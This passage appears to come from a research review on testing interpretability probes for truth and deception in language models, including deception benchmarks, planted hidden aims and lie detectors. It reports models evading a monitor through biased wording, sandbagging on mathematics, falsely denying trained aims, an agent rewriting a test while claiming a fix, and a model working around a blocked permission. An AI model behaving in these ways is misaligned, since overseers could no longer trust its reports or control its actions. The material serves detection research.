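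Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The swap in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant rather than a misleading success. A large percentage reduction in preference can leave behaviour unchanged, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and reducing this preference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this substantial for one component, because three such components together would change the answer.

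Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, where a swap along one direction made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. This is a strong objection, because a direction that only turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one sentence is not evidence of how the model stores locations.

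When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, swaps in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and swaps in the MLP flipped 4%, so neither group thinks the model stores the order of the names in the MLP. For a truth direction, it makes sense to work in the residual stream, compare each swap with a swap of the whole activation, and report how many answers flip as well as how far the preference moves.

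### Removing a direction without changing the judgement

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested directions that predict which of two answers people prefer. In each contrast pair, one text ended by saying that choice 1 was better and the other by saying that choice 2 was. An unsupervised probe took the first principal component of the differences within pairs, and a supervised probe used people's preferences as labels. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, both probes had F1 scores of roughly 0.8 and agreed with people more than the models' stated choices did.

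They then removed each direction from the last token's activation after every layer and asked the models to judge the answers again. The table gives the change in the models' F1 score.

| Model | Supervised direction removed | Unsupervised direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.03 | +0.03 |

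Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not use these directions when judging. The unsupervised method had done well on other checks. On six other datasets with Llama 3.1 70B, it found similar directions, mostly with absolute cosines above 0.7. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, with F1 scores of 0.95 or more on two of them. Stability and transfer therefore don't guarantee that a model uses a direction.

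The paper offers two explanations. First, many directions may separate good answers from bad ones, so removing one leaves the rest. This fits Roger's experiment, in which 20 CCS probes at right angles to each other were all accurate. Second, assessing a choice already written in the prompt may involve different features from making that choice. The probes read the activation at the token that names the choice, whereas a model acting as judge has to make the choice before producing that token.

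The choice of layer may also have contributed. Maiya and colleagues normally fitted their probes at the last layer, and a direction that separates good choices from bad ones there may not separate them in earlier layers, where the model may do much of the judging. Fitting a separate direction at each layer and removing all of them would be a harder test. Steering along the direction would also help, because a model with several copies of the information might respond to steering even if removing one copy has no effect.

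### Which features of a truth probe affect the answer

Tiwari and colleagues found a truth direction that affected a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements about cities, inventors, animals and other topics, and prompted it to answer incorrectly. Their probe was the general truth direction, which works on statements with or without "not", and it had an AUROC of 0.98 on this data. Removing this direction at one layer flipped 18% of the model's True/False answers.

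To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, the researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. One ranking used the alignment between each feature's direction and the probe, |w · dᵢ|. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference between "True" and "False". Shared features were near the top of both lists. They subtracted only the chosen features from the activation, which leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. The table compares sets of 16 features.

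| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, because removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared ones. All the outputs were still "True" or "False".

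Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature can point exactly along the probe and still be almost always zero. The features in the top row of the table were selected for both alignment and activity, and intervening on them flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. The probe therefore helped locate features the model uses, once the researchers combined its weights with the features' actual values.

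The 27% figure for shared features comes from removing 54 of them. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with 126 because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller. The effect also varied by subject, from no flips for animals to 24% for translations from Spanish.

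The large difference between shared and random features is much better evidence of a causal effect than the imbalance described earlier, in which nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues treat that imbalance as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the intervention, so about 80 of the 90 flips would have gone that way if the flipped answers had been picked at random.

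Reversing the question could show whether the shared features represent the truth of the claim or only a tendency to answer "True". If the prompt asks whether "This claim is wrong" is true or false, removing features that represent evidence for the claim should push the answer towards "True", while removing features that only make the model more likely to answer "True" should still push it towards "False".

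### Why an accurate probe can point in a useless direction

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how the method used to fit a probe can produce a direction that predicts well but has no effect on the model's output when changed. The paper's probes are trained on labelled data to predict a number, such as a year of birth. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error of the predictions. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

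Take the principal components of the activations as axes. The values along different components are uncorrelated, so the problem splits into a separate one for each component, and the best weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the target and the values along the component, σ² is the variance along the component, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0, in which the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

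In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance. The typical size is σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight of

σ_f / (σ√n),

which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. Component A has a standard deviation of 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target. Component B has a standard deviation of 0.001 and is unrelated to the target, so its sample covariance with the target is typically about 0.00001.

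| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 100 | 0.495 | 0.001 |

With ordinary least squares, the probe points almost entirely along B. This barely reduces its accuracy, because B varies so little that it typically changes the predictions by only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. But intervening along the probe's direction mostly changes B, which may have no effect on the output.

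Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a system with three hidden states. It has to track the probability of each state to predict the next symbol, and the researchers could calculate the correct output after any change to those probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, which completed prompts giving a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They replaced one person's value along a direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results and used DAS as a benchmark.

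| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

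The least-squares probes had the lowest prediction error but the worst intervention results. On Llama, swapping along the least-squares direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge directions were much closer to those from DAS, although each ridge probe was fitted only to predict the target and the interventions were used only to choose λ. Even the best directions on Llama removed only about half of the error.

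Testing on held-out data revealed the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. On Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. On the small transformer, the least-squares probe still predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet interventions along its direction still did nothing. The data in the main experiment on that model contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise cannot explain the result. The small covariances there must have another source, which Emneby and colleagues do not identify.

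Choosing directions with high variance can also fail. The best ridge direction on Llama had a variance of 3.8, while the first principal component had a variance of 25,570 and the ridge probe gave it little weight. PCA would have returned that first component. An unsupervised search by variance therefore avoids the low-variance directions that cause errors in least squares, but it can miss the target when the target's variance is also low. The theory covers probes that predict a continuous number, and Emneby and colleagues have not extended it to the logistic probes that most studies of truth use.

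### When a rival concept drives the answer

An intervention can succeed on a direction that tracks the wrong concept. If the prompt asks the model to answer as a Ptolemaic astronomer, the astronomer's opinion determines the output. Removing, adding or swapping the direction that tracks this opinion would then change the answers, while the same interventions with random directions of equal size would not. A researcher who had named the direction "truth" would have good evidence that the model uses it, but the name would still be wrong.

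To separate the two concepts, the researcher needs inputs and questions on which they differ. Suppose the astronomer accepts statement A, "The Sun travels around the Earth", which is false, and rejects statement B, "The Earth travels around the Sun", which is true. The researcher asks the model two questions about B, each time swapping in the direction's value from a run in which the model answers the same question about A. If the model represents truth, opinion and the word "Yes" along separate directions and uses all three, the results should be as follows.

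| Question about B | No swap | Swap truth | Swap opinion | Swap the word "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does the astronomer accept it? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Both questions are needed, because the first alone would not distinguish truth from a preference for the word "Yes", and the second alone would not distinguish that preference from opinion. Real directions may overlap, so that a swap along one would partly change the other, and the answers could fall between these patterns.

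A direction can also track the intended concept when the output doesn't depend on it, as with the starts of phrases in BERT. If the output didn't depend on a truth direction, that would count against the claim that the model uses the direction to produce its answers, but not against using the score in a monitor. The result would apply only to the output the researcher measured. For example, a truth direction might make no difference to a one-word answer but still affect the explanation the model gives when asked for its reasons.

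## Deception and intent, where the labels are in doubt

Comparing a direction's scores with labels assumes that the labels are right. That assumption is safe for "The Moon is smaller than the Earth", but a label of "deceptive" is a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and nobody has a record of either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack clearly labelled examples for testing a deception detector, and that this is the main obstacle to progress.

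Strategic deception here means that a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that makes an honest mistake doesn't qualify, and neither does one that knowingly says something false without trying to mislead anyone.

### From camouflage to tactical deceit

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986 for deception in animals.

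| Level | Example from life | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect's shape fools predators | An image generator's pictures fool the network that trained it |
| Conditioned | A dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before | A model gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, because of fine-tuning |
| Tactical | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

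One transcript rarely shows whether deception is conditioned or tactical. When a dog whines at the door, its owner can look sceptical and see whether the dog gives up. If it carries on, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A researcher can likewise change a prompt so that a false statement would no longer mislead anyone, and see whether the model still makes it.

It can be hard to tell intent to deceive from a learned habit, as with one model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide something or have just picked up a habit of critical wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because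 the training task was so narrow. If so, a direction that separated these summaries from fair ones could be tracking critical wording rather than intent to deceive.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Language models seldom deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers often put them in a story that calls for a lie. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK labels this reply dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience.

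Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this. It often suggested an AI safety researcher, but seldom did so for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question itself may have drawn attention to the fiction.

A wrong answer can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another test, the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to obstruct the user. This looks more like a refusal given in the required format than an attempt to mislead, although a weaker model might also try to deceive the user and then fail to conceal it.

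Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it claimed to be Qwen. This is a lie if judged by Gemini's usual answer, but Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. Gemini kept to the claim under most questioning, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. "Pretend you are Qwen" also did not have the same effect as "You are Qwen". The difference between the two wordings is more persuasive than Gemini's persistence, which alone would be weak evidence because a determined liar persists too.

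The same doubt applies to the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues collected, where the model switched to an answer preferred by a user who claimed expertise. The model may have changed its mind, since an expert's opinion is some evidence about the answer. If so, its new answer was an honest mistake, and a direction that tracks lying should not respond to it. The truth probes' AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases may therefore partly reflect mislabeled answers.

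### When a perfect detector scores worse

Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive and 100 labelled honest. In 20 of those labelled deceptive, the model is playing a part and doesn't intend to mislead anyone. One detector responds only to intent to mislead and never makes a mistake. Another responds to scripted falsehoods, whether or not the model intends to mislead.

| | Detector of intent | Detector of scripted falsehood |
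|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 80 with intent | 80 | 80 |
| Flags among the 20 role-plays | 0 | 20 |
| Flags among the 100 honest | 0 | 0 |
| Recall with the original labels | 80% | 100% |
| AUROC with the original labels | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Recall with corrected labels | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC with corrected labels | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Anyone choosing by the original labels would pick the wrong detector, because all 20 wrong labels are on role-play transcripts, the only kind on which the detectors differ. If the errors had fallen at random on ordinary honest transcripts, both detectors' scores would have dropped equally. Collecting 10,000 more transcripts in the same way would not help, because a fifth of those labeled deceptive would still be role-play.

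The two detectors disagree on exactly those 20 transcripts, so reading the disagreements is a quick way to find the problem. Bad labels matter even for unsupervised directions, because researchers often use labels to choose among thousands of sparse autoencoder features after training. With these labels, they would choose a feature for scripted falsehood and call it "deception".

### Five ways round the problem

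Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. One is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit, and a detector for them would catch any strategic deception that relies on stating a falsehood. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line in a story counts.

Another way to get labels is to take them from the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before answering. The label is usually clear when a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, but if it deceives without writing this, the transcript is wrongly labeled honest. A detector that does well when tested on these labels might therefore be responding only to text about deception.

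Researchers can also fine-tune a belief into a model, for example with invented documents that treat it as fact, and then train the model to deny it. Slocum and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning sometimes fails to instill the belief, especially when it is implausible, so researchers can't assume that it took hold. Training the model to deny the belief makes this even harder to check.

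When researchers study models that act, such as coding agents, they can compare what a model says with what it does. If an agent says it fixed a bug after rewriting the test, its actions contradict its words in a way that a chatbot's can't. But natural cases have more possible explanations, and many may be conditioned habits rather than deliberate deception. The last workaround is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they generalise. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but without clear examples of strategic deception, nobody could show that the detectors had generalised.

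They compare the task with explaining an animal's behaviour. A biologist can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. Still, they think the problem can be solved in principle, because biologists have identified tactical deception in some primates and crows.

### Supervised deception probes

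In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced supervised deception probes, which several later studies have tested. For the main probe, they told a model to be either honest or dishonest, followed each instruction with the same facts, and trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish the two cases. A reply's score is the probe's average score over its tokens, and the researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary chat replies would exceed it. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

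In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the texts, instead of from each text's average score. When they corrected this, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The training labels record which instruction the model received, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction rather than deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which probes still separated the instructions even though the inserted replies made no claim that could be true or false.

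Von Klinski and colleagues tested rival explanations directly. Besides placing true and false answers under the same character's prompt, they built three datasets in which truth runs against another attribute:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
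- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
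| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play stories | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Zou, principal component | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row comes closest to an unsupervised search. Zou and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the differences between activations under honest and untruthful instructions, without using labels for each reply. The direction separated true from false perfectly when Nora's belief was the only competing factor, but it almost always ranked a false answer that obeyed the formatting rule above a true one. Someone who checked it only against a character's belief would have had good reason to call it "honesty".

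Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so its success on compliance and likelihood is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 under the characters' prompts is more informative. There are probably other rival concepts to find. On Gemma 4, the earlier probe, which uses the question "Did you lie?", scored almost perfectly on all three datasets but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

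### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on a wider range of cases from four open models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how the benchmark defines a lie in several settings. In instructed lies, the model is told to deceive and gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. In other settings, the model denies knowing an answer when the user states a harmful aim, or chooses a different answer from its usual one. In the "convincing game", it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The benchmark also includes models fine-tuned to lie.

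According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark's creators tested probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and a method based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. In many settings, both had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag.

Some of the labels may be wrong. The convincing game resembles the prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, so some statements labeled as lies may be sincere. Cooney and colleagues also used a model without safety refusals to check the setting in which the tested model changes its multiple-choice answer under pressure. The checker marked the answer key wrong for 20% of the source questions and marked another 10% as having several correct answers or none. On transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, its labels differed from 13% of the "honest" labels and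 34% of the "lie" labels.

If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of ½(0.66 + 0.87) = 0.77. The real effect is probably smaller, because the reviewing model makes mistakes and because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model that made it believed, not on the answer key. Wrong labels of this kind could lower a detector's score considerably, but they would not bring a perfect detector down to 0.5.

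### Quirky models

Another approach is to train a known answer into the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models, covering 12 tasks, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62, when the prompt contained "Bob".

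Their hardest test trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the probe recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that had learned Bob's errors, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one that had learned the right answers in Alice's prompts. They averaged 0.53 and 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap.

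| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component | 54% | 36% |

The unsupervised methods did much worse with all the data, even though their main attraction is that they can use unlabelled data. One likely reason is that the model's output always matches the truth in Alice's prompts but often conflicts with it in Bob's, so a search that includes Bob's prompts may find a direction that tracks the output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. Restricting the search to trusted questions supplies some of the information that labels would.

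Varying the wording of the prompts reduced performance even more. On Mistral 7B, with training on Alice's easy questions, CCS fell from 67% of the gap to −1% and the first principal component from 59% to 6%, while the labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. The right answer was still in the activations, but the unsupervised methods no longer found it.

Some of the results are encouraging. When CCS and the principal component worked well on Alice's prompts, they usually worked on Bob's too. They also rarely switched to tracking the model's output in Bob's prompts, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in later layers.

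None of this tests for intent. A model that gives wrong answers whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt is showing a conditioned response, like the model that gives Alice wrong answers. Some of the prompts are about whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere, so a reply to those that matches Bob's mistake is correct.

Researchers can also test unsupervised features by planting a secret in a model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data or prompt. They recovered the word with sparse autoencoders and with the logit lens, which converts an activation partway through the network into a guess at the next word. As in tests of autoencoders on artificial data, the correct answer is known. But finding the word shows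 only that the activations encode it, because the model could give suitable hints without representing the word as a secret.

### Hidden aims and false denials

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing. Asking the models is an unreliable check, because Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for such models, produced confessions to hidden traits that nobody had trained into it on up to 20% of questions.

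They therefore trained 13 models of seven kinds and tested whether some of the beliefs showed up in other tasks. One kind treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It should choose the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Across such tasks, the gender models built on the newer of two base models used the trained gender 78% of the time. Another kind deliberately does badly at mathematics in English, and it reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

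The researchers also kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. The table compares median results for prompted lies with those for the trained models. All three detectors are supervised.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
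| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so it still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place. When the gender instructions came from a prompt instead of training, that probe was still at chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. Training seems to have weakened the "Did you lie?" probe, whereas the first probe could not reliably detect this kind of lie in either setting.

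A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Researchers must detect a lie in some way to prove that a model is lying, so the test can't include lies that no method can detect.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on models from the same collection. They trained larger supervised probes on about 153,000 transcripts. In about half of these, a statement contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, and the rest were honest. They then compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden aim, one truthfully and the other falsely. A probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995, although the text alone cannot distinguish them.

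The AUROC for false denials was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models. These figures don't depend on a threshold, and the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement over Cooney's results. The probes also added little to a simpler measure, how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked, which had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe.

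On the eighth model, which underperforms at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and the label was wrong, because the model may not have believed in that context that it had the aim. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The rise fits their explanation, but the example also made the denial contradict earlier text, which is what the probe had learned to detect. If researchers can blame the label whenever a detector fails, the test cannot provide evidence against the detector. They would need to establish what the model believes before looking at the scores.

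Even within one model, it can be unclear whose belief counts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of those to free users. The denials to free users are false as descriptions of the model, yet they may match what it represents about itself in that setting. An auditor who wanted to know about the whole model would call the 2% result a failure, while a researcher studying belief in one conversation might not.

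### Does planted behaviour resemble the natural kind?

Cooney and colleagues doubt that their models lie in the way a deployed model would. They produced the training examples by prompting a model to behave as intended and then removed the prompt, so the trained behaviour probably still resembles prompted behaviour. Natural lying could develop at any stage of training and affect the activations differently. The 13 models also come from only two closely related base models.

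Political censorship provides the closest thing to a natural test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked 90 sensitive questions of models developed in China, which give a mix of true and false answers. Every type of probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Interpretability researchers had not planted this behaviour, so the result is good evidence that supervised probes can work outside artificial tests.

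The labels still measure falsehood more directly than belief. A separate language model graded the answers, and the researchers dropped those with uncertain grades, which makes the task easier. A model that sometimes answers truthfully presumably has the information, but its false answers may also share an official tone that a probe could detect. Testing the probe on true answers rewritten in that tone would help show whether it detects deception or tone. The same transcripts would also be useful for testing unsupervised directions.

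### Deception features in practice

Naming is also a problem for sparse autoencoder features. A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compares features on 3,573 pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair hides a planted aim and the other admits it. Because the two replies are worded differently, features that differ between them might track the vocabulary of confession. Comparing two models that give the same denial, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, would rule out that explanation.

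The AI company Anthropic has used such features on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of third-party notes on the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The names of its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the notes describes an incident in which features named "evasion/bypassing" and "concealed/hidden/covert" became active as the model wrote a workaround for a blocked permission setting.

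The evidence in the notes is that the features were active during behaviour that fitted their names, and that Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. Gradients are a reasonable way to choose candidates, but they only predict the effect of a small change. The features that Tiwari and colleagues chose by gradient alone flipped few answers when removed.

Neither kind of evidence shows that a feature named "concealed/hidden/covert" tracks an intention to conceal. Code that bypasses a restriction looks much the same whether the programmer means to hide it or has permission to write it. One test would be to have the model write the same workaround twice, once against the user's wishes and once at the user's request. A feature for the model's own concealment should be much more active the first time, while a feature for code that evades restrictions should respond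 equally to both.
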